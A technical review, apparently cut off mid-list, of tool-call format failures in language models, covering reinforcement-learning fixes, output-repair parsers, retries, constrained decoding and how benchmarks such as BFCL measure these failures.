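The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the replies to the same request:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

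Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If only one of the four replies leaves out the call's tags, training makes that reply's wording less likely.

The third row of the table shows a weakness in the reward, which is higher for calling the wrong tool than for misnaming one argument. *MATCH* (2026) prevents this by giving no credit for arguments attached to a wrong tool. It also keeps the format reward small, so that correctness counts for more, and applies a fixed penalty if a required call is missing. But it leaves requests that need a plain reply out of this stage of training, so the stage doesn't train the model to reply without calling a tool.

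Qian and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same 4,000 requests. These are the overall BFCL scores:

| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% |

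Reinforcement learning was clearly better for the Qwen models but not for Llama. Its effect on unnecessary calls also varied. When no suitable tool was available, the 7B model correctly made no call in 76.7% of cases, up from 62.7%, but the 1.5B model's rate fell from 82.5% to 56.4%. When Qian and colleagues also rewarded the 1.5B model for longer thoughts, its rate dropped to 4.5%.

Qian and colleagues replaced the real tool and argument names with random ones in a quarter of their training requests, so the model had to read the descriptions. This might weaken the preference for familiar tool names that Qi, Tang and colleagues found, but Qian and colleagues didn't test it separately.

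BFCL's overall score doesn't measure the format itself. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, did so when they repeated the training with the same data and rewards:

| Model | Training | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | None | 4.74% | 17.88% |
| | GRPO | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 0% | 29.26% |
| | GDPO | 80.66% | 32.81% |
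| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 58.37% | 31.90% |
| | GRPO | 81.64% | 39.20% |
| | GDPO | 82.23% | 40.87% |

The original 1.5B model's 4.74% refers to the layout of tags that the prompt required, not to the format Qwen's developers had taught it.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, corrects a flaw in how GRPO combines rewards. Suppose a model writes two replies, and each can earn one point for format and one for correctness. If the first reply earns nothing, GRPO gives the second the same advantage, about 0.71, whether it earned one point or two. GDPO calculates an advantage for each reward separately and adds them, so the second reply gets about 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for two.

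Removing the standard deviation from GRPO's formula also distinguishes these two cases, but a model trained this way never learned the format. Its accuracy was still within a point of ordinary GRPO's, so the test software must have been able to parse its calls without the required format. Even with GDPO, the 1.5B and 3B models broke the format in nearly a fifth of their replies.

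## Prompts, output repair and constrained decoding

Training doesn't remove every format failure, and many developers can't retrain the model they use. They can still improve the prompt, repair the model's output, or have the server block invalid tokens as the model writes.

### Instructions and examples

Xu and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt separately. One was a system prompt that set out a layout with "Task:" and "Action:" labels and told the model to write only code. The other added three worked examples, which a search program picked for their similarity to the new request. It picked from 18 examples for the OpenWeather task and 10 for Home Search, where a model has to combine several of 15 functions to look for a house.

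| Task | Model | Documentation only | With system prompt | With three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWeather | GPT-4 | 81.3% | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| | LLaMA-30B | 39.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| | StarCoder | 32.0% | 71.0% | 91.0% |
| | CodeGen-16B-mono | 7.0% | 32.0% | 63.7% |
| Home Search | GPT-4 | 76.6% | 72.7% | 97.0% |
| | LLaMA-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| | StarCoder | 7.0% | 2.0% | 82.0% |
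| | CodeGen-16B-mono | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% |

On OpenWeather, the system prompt more than doubled StarCoder's success rate. Without it, 23% of StarCoder's replies wouldn't run. Fixing all of those replies would have brought its success rate to 55% at most, so the prompt must also have helped the model choose functions or fill in arguments.

On Home Search, the examples helped all four models and the system prompt helped none. No example used the same combination of functions as a test request, so the models couldn't just copy one. But each example shows both the format and how to use the functions, so it's unclear from these results how much each helped.

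GPT-4 did slightly worse with the system prompt alone and best with both changes, at 99% on OpenWeather and 98% on Home Search. The system prompt mattered less after fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues removed it from a fine-tuned LLaMA-30B but kept the examples, the model did not do worse on any of the eight ToolBench tasks.

The three open models had no chat training. Examples may help less with a chat-tuned model like LLaMA-2-chat, which kept adding sentences in ToolEyes even when given five examples.

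### Repairing the output

The simplest repair is a stop sequence, a string at which the server stops generating. Xu and colleagues cut each reply at stop sequences chosen for the task. This works if the unwanted text starts on a new line or with predictable words. A stop sequence can't remove "Please provide the result." when the sentence comes directly after the closing bracket. Stopping at the first closing bracket would cut off any call that contains a nested object.

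A more tolerant parser can handle that sentence, as well as stray backslashes:

1. Find "Action Input:" and go to the first `{` after it. If there isn't one, go to step 6.
2. Read one complete JSON object and ignore everything after it. If this works, go to step 4.
3. If the parser stopped at an illegal escape, go through the object from left to right. At each backslash, look at the next character. If JSON allows the pair, keep both characters and move past them. Otherwise, delete the backslash. Then try to read the object again, and go to step 6 if it still doesn't parse.
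4. Look up the tool's name exactly as written. If no tool has that name, delete any backslashes before underscores and look again. If there is still no match, go to step 6.
5. Check the arguments against the schema. If they pass, run the tool and stop.
6. Send the model the error and ask for a new call.

Python's standard JSON library already has a function for step 2, `raw_decode`, which returns the object and the position where it ended.

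Here is a turn with a sentence after the arguments:

```
Action: get_current_temperature
Action Input: {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}Please provide the result.
```

Step 2 reads as far as the closing bracket and drops the sentence. The name and arguments are correct, so the tool runs.

The next turn has backslashes in the name of a database tool and in one of its arguments:

```
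Action: run\_query
Action Input: {"db\_name": "shop", "sql": "SELECT name FROM users"}
```

Step 2 fails at `\_`, so step 3 deletes the backslash and recovers `db_name`. Step 4 finds no tool called `run\_query`, tries again without the backslash and finds `run_query`.

It might seem easier to delete every backslash before an underscore from the start, but that would damage this correct call:

```
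Action: run_query
Action Input: {"db_name": "shop", "sql": "SELECT name FROM users WHERE name LIKE 'test\\_%'"}
```

In a PostgreSQL search pattern, an underscore stands for any single character, and `\_` means an actual underscore. The backslash must be doubled in JSON, giving `\\_`. If a program replaces `\_` with `_` in the raw text, one backslash remains before the underscore, and the call no longer parses. Making the replacement after parsing is worse because the pattern `test\_%` becomes `test_%`, which also matches "tester", and the database returns the wrong rows without an error. The algorithm above does not change this call because it parses at step 2.

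The algorithm can still go wrong if the model writes `'test\_%'` with a single backslash instead of two. Step 3 treats the backslash as Markdown escaping and deletes it, although the query needs it. It is safer to repair only names, which the program can check against the schema, and to request a new call when the illegal escape is inside code, a query or a file path.

Step 2 also relies on the first object being the right one. *templar* (2026), which describes a system for creating radiology report templates, reports 17 outputs in which the model restarted partway through. Its repair program separates the attempts, removes incomplete endings and discards extra closing brackets. It never adds a key or a value, and the result still has to match the schema. With a truncated call such as `{"location": "Par`, this approach would drop the unfinished argument. The schema check would then report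 a missing location, and the tool wouldn't search for "Par".

A second model can also repair the output. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Haiku reformat replies that didn't parse, which improved scores for JSON and for YAML, another data format. This requires an extra model call, and the second model could change the values in a function call while rewriting it.

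### Retrying

If repair fails, the program can send the error back to the model, as Yang and colleagues' SWE-agent does until it receives a valid reply. SWE-agent then removes all but the first error message from the model's context to keep the context short.

A developer can also limit the number of attempts. Three are enough for occasional mistakes. If a model breaks the format in one reply out of ten and each attempt is independent, it will fail three times in a row at about one step in a thousand. But attempts often aren't independent. In MINT, Vicuna-1.5-13B kept writing backslashes even after writing an apology for them, so a higher limit would only have produced more replies with the same error.

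*GPTNT* (2026) describes a benchmark in which two agents cooperate to defuse a bomb in a video game, so a wasted turn uses up limited time. The software first tries to recover the intended action, and it gives the model no warning about small deviations. For more noticeable faults, such as text after the action's closing tag, it still carries out the action but warns the model on its next turn.

Retry rules also affect training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compares how several reinforcement learning systems for programming agents handle malformed turns. When they find no call, SkyRL and miles send the model a message about the format and continue. Prime-RL and slime end the attempt and grade the code as it stands, so if the model has already fixed the bug, the malformed reply may not lower its grade. SkyRL also trains on the turns it rejected, whereas Golubev and colleagues excluded such turns from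 the loss.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents some faults from occurring in the first place. Before the model chooses each token, the server sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. With the invented probabilities for the chat model that has just written `{"q": "Minecraft"}`, Z is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 if the grammar allows only a line break or the end of the turn.

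| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Please" | 0.40 | 0 |
| End of turn | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Line break | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0 |

The server repeats this for every token. If the grammar covers the whole reply and the model finishes before its output limit, the result will parse. A grammar made from the full schema can also enforce required arguments, types and lists of permitted values.

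Constrained decoding can't make the values correct. If `location` can be any string and the model gives "London" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3, the grammar allows both, and London remains twice as likely. Similarly, a grammar can rule out tools that don't exist, but as *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't change which function the model has selected.

A grammar that applies from the first token also forces the model to make a call, even if the user only said hello. BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a receipt-reading program that is given a photo of an elephant. If the schema has fields only for a receipt, the model's output can't indicate that the photo doesn't show one. A developer could add an option to the schema for photos that don't show a receipt.

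Another solution is to constrain only the call. Red Hat (2025) describes a vLLM feature called structural tags, which lets a model write freely, switch to a constrained tool call and then return to ordinary text. The model still has to start the call itself, so structural tags don't help if it never does. When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in 2024, its function calling could also return a sentence along with the call, while Structured Outputs returned only JSON, according to a comment quoted by Willison.

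The server also has to support the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on 9,558 schemas, including 1,707 for function calls. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial systems from OpenAI and Google supported the fewest on nearly every dataset, but when they accepted a schema, their output almost always matched it. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still supported only part of JSON Schema and rejected some of the benchmark's schemas.

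Constrained decoding can be faster or slower than ordinary generation, depending on the system. On the function-call schemas, Llama 3.1 8B took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, 6.4 milliseconds with Guidance, and about 30 milliseconds with llama.cpp or Outlines. Guidance saves time by filling in text that the schema fully determines, such as the rest of an argument's name, without running the model for each token. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

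### The dispute over accuracy

Geng and colleagues report that constrained decoding improved results by up to 4%. Tam and colleagues had reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2024. They tested five models on reasoning and classification, with different degrees of restriction, and found that stricter formats generally made reasoning worse. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

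| Model | Free text | JSON without a schema | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

The prompts in this table only asked for JSON, and no software blocked any tokens, so constrained decoding can't have caused these losses. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors weren't the main cause either. On Last Letter, where a model joins the last letters of four names, LLaMA-3-8B scored 38 points lower in JSON even though only 0.15% of its replies failed to parse. But on GSM8K, 60% of Claude's JSON replies failed to parse, which probably explains much of its drop in score.

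They found that field order in JSON mode was another cause. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put "answer" before "reason", so it answered before it had reasoned. On classification tasks, which need little reasoning, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the study on behalf of .txt, which develops structured-generation software. Kurt's main objection was that the prompts differed. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model to "use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or give a schema.

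Kurt also criticised using Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers from free text. Accuracy on one set of recorded LLaMA replies was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with more flexible patterns. Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after reading the replies, which gave them an advantage. Still, changing only the parser raised the measured accuracy by 26 points.

With new prompts, LLaMA-3-8B did slightly better when software enforced the structure:

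| Task | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The Last Letter test has 150 questions, so the four-point gain is six questions and could be due to chance. Both Last Letter scores also come from prompts that asked for JSON, so they show that enforcing the format did no harm on this test, but not whether asking for JSON does. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* (Castillo, 2024) reports independent tests in which structured output lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on some tasks. The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear.

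*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separately measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it in six open models. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy didn't benefit because the scoring also accepted answers from invalid replies. Enforcement should be more valuable for function calls, since an invalid call usually doesn't run, but Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling.

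Three newer closed models scored no lower on average when prompted to use a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on maths when the decoder enforced XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of the answer. It did not have this problem with enforced JSON, so it may have learned to work under constraints only in that format.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* attributes more of the accuracy loss to enforcing JSON. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another.

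Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement does no harm under certain conditions. By the formula above, the probability of writing the whole correct answer becomes

new probability = old probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

with one Z for each token. No Z can be greater than 1, so the probability can't fall. The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and that the grammar allows the correct answer. JSON mode broke the second assumption when it blocked GPT-4o's correct escape for é.

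The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Suppose a model gives these replies, with invented probabilities:

| Reply | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In JSON | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| In prose | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With a strict parser, the model scores 10%. If the server forces it to begin with a JSON bracket, it scores 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Without that constraint, the model would have scored 60% with a parser that also accepted prose. Forcing the bracket can therefore look helpful or harmful, depending on which parser is used for the unconstrained score.

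Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement helped most when it also ruled out impossible answers. On Last Letter, requiring exactly four letters raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 60.7% to 66.1% in plain text. A list of permitted units can help function calls in the same way, but there is no such list for cities or search terms.

### Room to reason before the call

The largest loss occurs when the format leaves no room for reasoning. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, had GPT-4o-mini answer 100 difficult maths problems in four ways:

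| Required output | Correct |
|---|---|
| Free text | 60% |
| JSON mode without a schema | 51% |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced function call | 10% |

When the call was forced, the model wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, the model made one for only eight problems and scored 57%. The function's only purpose was to submit an answer, so the test is weak evidence about simple requests such as looking up the weather. It is more relevant to calls whose arguments the model has to work out.

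Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with Fan's long JSON schema. Fan attributes most of the drop to replies that reached the output limit. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model, which may be because they used simpler schemas.

Both studies recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model solve the problem before formatting the answer. In Fan's test, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text. In Lee and colleagues' test, formatting the answer in a second step significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them for two.

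A second step isn't always necessary. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, after which the server enforces the format. This suits ReAct because the Thought comes before the Action, so a server could leave the Thought unconstrained and enforce the grammar only for the tool's name and arguments.

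### Calls without JSON

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, avoid JSON altogether. A first model thinks about the request and then lists every available tool with YES or NO beside it. A program runs the tools marked YES, and a second model call can then write the reply to the user. For a customer-service agent, the list might look like this:

```
Website Information – NO
Talk to a Human – YES
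Past Purchases – NO
```

Johnson and colleagues compared this with ordinary function calling in ten models. They wrote 16 messages for a music venue's customer service assistant with seven tools and 16 for a mental health assistant with eight. With each method, they ran every message five times on each of two versions of the prompt, for 640 trials per model and 6,400 in total. A trial counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set of tools.

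Average accuracy rose from 69.1% with ordinary function calls to 87.5% with the lists. Open models gained 26.1 points and closed models 10.6. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Ordinary function calls | YES/NO list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 72% |

The lists also used 31% fewer tokens because the prompt no longer contained JSON tool definitions. But the replies became longer, since the model had to name every tool even when it needed none.

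The tools in this test had no arguments, which are the hardest part of the format, so the test can't show whether the lists would prevent backslashes, missing fields or wrong types. Johnson and colleagues say that a similar system could pass arguments, but they didn't test one. A tool that needs a city and a unit would require some way to mark where each value begins and ends, which is part of the problem that JSON solves.

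The comparison also changed more than the format. With the list prompt, the model had to think first and consider every tool, and the choice of tools was separate from the reply. The study didn't test a JSON object with a field for reasoning and a true-or-false value for each tool, which would have shown how much JSON itself mattered.

Some of the gain may come from serving software. Johnson and colleagues ran the open models through Together AI, and tests of Kimi K2 on different hosts have found that its function calls depend heavily on the tool template and tool-call parser. A YES/NO list needs neither. Without Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout, the average gain falls from 18 points to about 12.

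## How format failures are measured

Researchers measure format failures by counting valid turns, failed runs, readable replies or matches with a reference call. The same model can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

### Valid turns and correct turns

In ToolEyes, Ye and colleagues calculate the format score from every turn in which the model calls a tool:

format score = valid turns / all tool-calling turns

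A turn is valid if it contains the required keywords and no redundant sentence that prevents extraction. The tool-selection score uses only the valid turns:

tool-selection score = Σ (match with the documentation × match with the stated thought) / valid turns

The first match is 1 or 0, and the second is GPT-4's rating between 0 and 1. Turns that broke the format don't lower this score, because they aren't in the sum or in the number it is divided by. Here are two invented models with 100 turns each, assuming that every call suits the stated thought:

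| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid turns | 4 | 95 |
| Valid turns with a correct call | 4 | 76 |
| Format score | 4% | 95% |
| Tool-selection score | 100% | 80% |
| Correct calls as a share of all turns | 4% | 76% |

Model A has the better tool-selection score, but 96 of its 100 turns never reach a tool. Its four valid turns may also have been the easiest. Multiplying the two scores gives the last row, which is closer to what a user would experience.

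Even among valid turns, the larger Vicuna model's calls matched the documentation less often than the smaller model's. The larger model also added far more redundant sentences, so the gap would probably be wider over all turns.

The overall ToolEyes score is the average of five scores, so format accounts directly for at most 20 points out of 100. Format failures can also lower the other scores. For example, a model that doesn't answer within nine turns gets zero for its answer, however good its reasoning was.

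### From turns to whole tasks

MINT reports missing tags as the number of failed turns per task, which depends on how many turns the tasks take. In ToolEyes, GPT-4 averaged 2.8 turns per request and LLaMA-2-chat-7B averaged 7.0. If both had broken the format in 10% of their turns, GPT-4 would have had 0.28 failed turns per request and LLaMA-2-chat-7B would have had 0.70. Dividing failed turns by total turns removes this difference.

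AgentBench instead gives each run one label for how it ended, so a run with several malformed turns may count only as having run out of turns. Such labels can also be misleading. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) reports that 64 runs by one model, which it calls L14, ended with the label "text_reply_no_tool_call". In 60 of them, the final reply was a tool call, often unfinished, in a layout that the serving program Ollama didn't recognise. The other four final replies were JSON arguments without a function name. L14 also wrote 202 calls that Ollama parsed normally, so it usually used the right layout, but a single lapse ended the run.

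Seal-Tools measures format accuracy on single replies. The score is easy to interpret, but it can't show whether a model keeps the format after several tool results or corrects itself after an error.

A small failure rate per turn can become a large one per task. Suppose 95% of turns are valid, each task takes nine turns, and failures are independent. The share of tasks without a format failure is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. If one failure ends the task, more than a third of the tasks are lost. Retries change this a lot:

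| After a malformed turn | Tasks that survive nine turns |
|---|---|
| The task ends | 0.95⁹ = 63% |
| One retry, which fails 5% of the time | 0.9975⁹ = 98% |
| One retry, which fails half of the time | 0.975⁹ = 80% |

Failures may not be independent, though. Suppose 45 of the 900 turns in 100 nine-turn tasks are malformed, a rate of 5%. If each malformed turn is in a different task, 55 tasks have no failures. If all 45 are in the same five tasks, 95 tasks have none. A fault that depends on the tool's name, like Vicuna's backslashes, would tend to be concentrated in fewer tasks, as in the second case.

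In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on AI agent failures. They argue that long tasks fail more often than a constant error rate would predict, because agents rarely detect and undo an early mistake. This should apply less to format failures, since the parser detects them immediately and can return an error to the model.

Recovery rates from Agent-Diff give some support for this. Pysklo and colleagues had a model label the errors in 4,032 runs. Agents recovered from up to 54.8% of execution errors, which usually produce an error message, but never recovered when they left part of the task undone. Execution errors aren't the same as format failures, but in both cases the model can learn what went wrong.

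*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) notes that most large benchmarks score task success rather than the correctness of each call. Agent-Diff, for example, scores a task by comparing the contents of a simulated office service before and after the run. A malformed turn doesn't lower the score if the agent recovers, so you can't estimate how often the format broke from the score.

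### One set of outputs, two parsers

Suppose a model has to call `getTemperature` for Paris. A strict parser requires the whole reply to be a JSON object with the keys `name` and `arguments`. A tolerant parser reads the first complete JSON object in the reply, ignores any text around it, and also accepts the keys `function` and `parameters`. Here are five replies:

| Reply | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
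|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "getTemperature", "arguments": {"location": "Paris"}}` | accepts | accepts |
| The same object after "Sure! I can help you with that." | rejects | accepts |
| The same object in a Markdown code block | rejects | accepts |
| `{"function": "getTemperature", "parameters": {"location": "Paris"}}` | rejects | accepts |
| `{"name": "getTemperature", "arguments": {"location": "Par` | rejects | rejects |
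| Failure rate | 80% | 20% |

The model's output is the same in both columns, so each failure rate depends on both the model and the parser. The lower rate isn't always better. If a user asks how to call the weather tool and the model prints an example, the tolerant parser will parse the example as a real call.

Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, did this comparison on 1,000 real replies. They gave five models with fewer than two billion parameters 100 prompts each, once always taking the most likely token and once with random sampling. Every prompt named the tool and listed all the arguments, so the models only had to write them as JSON. The tolerant parser removed code-block markers and kept everything from the first opening bracket to the last closing one. These are the results for the two best models:

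| Model | Token choice | Whole reply is valid JSON | Valid JSON after extraction | Correct call after extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | most likely | 0% | 82% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | random | 0% | 54% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | most likely | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | random | 5% | 83% | 79% |

Five of the 1,000 replies passed the strict test. More would probably have passed if Shahriar and Mastoi had used the models' chat templates.

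Their tolerant parser reads everything between the first and last brackets. If a model writes the same object twice, that text isn't valid JSON and the parser rejects it, although a parser that stopped after the first object would accept it. Calling a parser "tolerant" therefore doesn't fully specify which outputs it accepts.

An average can also hide a fault that affects only one tool. When Qwen2.5-1.5B always took the most likely token, it got every calculation, email and to-do request right and every weather request wrong. All 20 weather failures were formatting errors that the parser couldn't repair.

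Some benchmarks accept calls in several formats but score the parsed result strictly. The parser in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) accepts six keys for the tool's name and several layouts for the call. If none of them fits, it records an empty list of calls, which counts as an omitted call. The results therefore don't distinguish between a model that writes a broken call and one that writes no call, although the two errors need different remedies.

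### Several faults in one output

In their weather test, Xu and colleagues recorded only the first fault in each reply, checking first for output that wouldn't run, then for a wrong function, then for wrong arguments. A reply containing an explanation, the wrong function and the wrong city would therefore have counted only as non-executable.

The rule keeps the percentages from adding up to more than the total failure rate, but it makes the later categories hard to compare. StarCoder chose a wrong function in 22% of requests and CodeGen in 30%, so StarCoder seems better at choosing functions. But 23% of StarCoder's replies wouldn't run, and nobody counted the wrong functions in those. The true share could be anywhere from 22% to 45%. Dividing by the replies that reached each check gives a fairer comparison:

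| Model | Wrong function, among replies that ran | Wrong arguments, among those with the right function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 95 (0%) | 14 of 95 (15%) |
| LLaMA-30B | 22 of 93 (24%) | 32 of 71 (45%) |
| StarCoder | 22 of 77 (29%) | 23 of 55 (42%) |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 30 of 100 (30%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |

StarCoder and CodeGen now look almost equally good at choosing functions, and CodeGen's weakness is in the arguments it writes for them. These rates are still imperfect because the requests that led StarCoder to write unusable output may have been harder than the rest.

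*Agent Seer* (2026) classifies faulty arguments differently, assigning each failing record to the check on which it scored lowest. This rule puts 223 records under value accuracy and 35 under format. It leaves out a minor format fault when the same record also contains a badly wrong value, whereas Xu and colleagues' rule would leave out the wrong value. The totals are larger when *Agent Seer* counts every check with an imperfect score.

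The alternative is to label every error. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators labelled the errors in 148 agent runs, with formatting errors as a separate category. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per run, so a single label per run would have discarded most of them. Human labelling is slow, but the models of the time were a poor substitute. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on identifying both the type and location of errors.

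### Unequal prompts

Even with a fair parser, a comparison is skewed if the models get different prompts. ToolEyes gave worked examples only to the open chat models. Once text-davinci-003 had them too, it pulled well ahead of Vicuna-1.5-7B. ToolEyes doesn't report how Vicuna did without examples, so its ranking compares combinations of model and prompt. A better design would test every model with and without examples.

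The same problem arises with models that have learned their own call format. BFCL, the Berkeley leaderboard, can test a model in two modes. In function-calling mode, the server inserts the tools and parses the calls. In prompt mode, the tools are listed as ordinary text in the prompt, and the benchmark parses the call from the model's reply. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested models in both modes where they supported both, reporting the better result, and tested the rest in prompt mode.

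Reporting only the better of a model's results from two modes avoids penalising it for an unfamiliar format, but it gives models tested in both modes two chances at a high score. If a model is equally good in both modes, and each result is independently as likely to be slightly too high as too low, the better result will be too high three times out of four. Reporting both results would avoid this bias.

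### The Berkeley leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) scores many calls by their structure. A program parses the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST) and compares the function's name and each argument's name and value with a reference. The order of the arguments doesn't matter. Because no function has to run, the method works for thousands of functions.

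The resulting accuracy figure doesn't separate calls that the program can't read from calls with a wrong function or a wrong value.

Structural matching can also reject a call over a layout detail. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) gives the example of a model that chooses `math.gcd` and the right numbers but writes the keys `function_name` and `parameters` instead of `name` and `arguments`. The paper's standard scorer, based on BFCL, marks this call wrong.

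They added a prompt that specified the expected keys and scored the same replies twice, once with the standard scorer and once with a version that also accepted the alternative keys. The table shows how much the prompt changed accuracy on 300 requests:

| Model | Standard scorer | Alternative keys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +19.3 points | +17.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +20.3 points | −9.0 points |
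| Qwen3-8B | +14.3 points | +4.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +3.0 points | −10.3 points |

The prompt led Qwen3-4B to use the right keys but made its choice of functions or arguments worse. The standard scorer still shows a large improvement in function calling. The prompt may still be worth using for a developer whose parser accepts only those keys.

BFCL has grown well beyond structural matching. According to Salesforce, the second version added functions and prompts from the community, the third added tasks with several turns, and the fourth added web search, memory and format sensitivity. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists 5,106 tests:

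| Type of test | Number |
|---|---|
| Single-turn requests that need a call | 2,517 |
| Single-turn requests that no available function fits | 1,124 |
| Multi-turn tasks | 800 |
| Memory | 465 |
| Web search | 200 |

In one of the 1,124 tests where no function fits, the user asks for the area of a triangle and the only function calculates body mass index. The correct response is to make no call. These tests balance the others, because a model that always makes a call should fail all of them. But if the scoring software treats unreadable output as "no call", a model whose calls are all malformed will pass all 1,124.

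In the multi-turn tests, a turn fails immediately if it contains no readable call, whatever else the model wrote (*PROOF-Gen*, 2026).

Sometimes the test software fails before the model has answered. *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026) found that four of the 3,641 single-turn tests had an empty list of tools, and its software rejected them. These four tests would wrongly count as failures of the model, though they hardly affect the average.

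A format-sensitivity test measures how much the results change when the required format does. EvalScope mentions format sensitivity as part of BFCL's fourth version, but none of the test groups it lists measures it, so the overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. *Notation Matters* (2026) keeps BFCL's requests and reference answers but writes the tool definitions in another notation, explains that notation in the prompt and requires the calls to use it too. The entire reply must parse. Chen and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models for the same calls with three equivalent sets of keys. A model that does well with only one format may have learned that format better than it has learned to call tools.

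Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that function-calling mode changes the kind of error models make. They cite figures from Patil and colleagues showing that, on BFCL requests needing multiple function calls, models in this mode averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls, compared with 21 for prompted models. These figures support only part of the conclusion, because they show more errors of one kind, probably too many or too few calls, but there are no matching figures for malformed calls. The two groups may also have contained different models.

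A benchmark's verdict can also be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL's fourth version, and disagreed with the official result in 92 of them (18.5%). Some benchmarks rejected successful runs, and others accepted incomplete ones. Fixed parsing rules give the same result each time, but LiveMCPBench uses a language model as judge, and 23 evaluations of the same set-up gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

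### What a test should report

A reader needs at least five things to interpret a format-failure rate.

1. Raw output. Publish each reply as it was before parsing, along with the exact prompt, including the chat template and any worked examples. *AGIBenchmark* could identify the 60 unrecognised calls only because it had kept the replies.
2. Parser rules. Name the software and its version, and list what it ignores, repairs or rejects. A second score from a strict parser shows how much the result depends on repairs.
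3. Retries allowed. Give the success rate on the first attempt and after retries, as Vaghasiya and colleagues do in their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. A model that succeeds on its third attempt may be good enough for a background task but too slow for a phone call.
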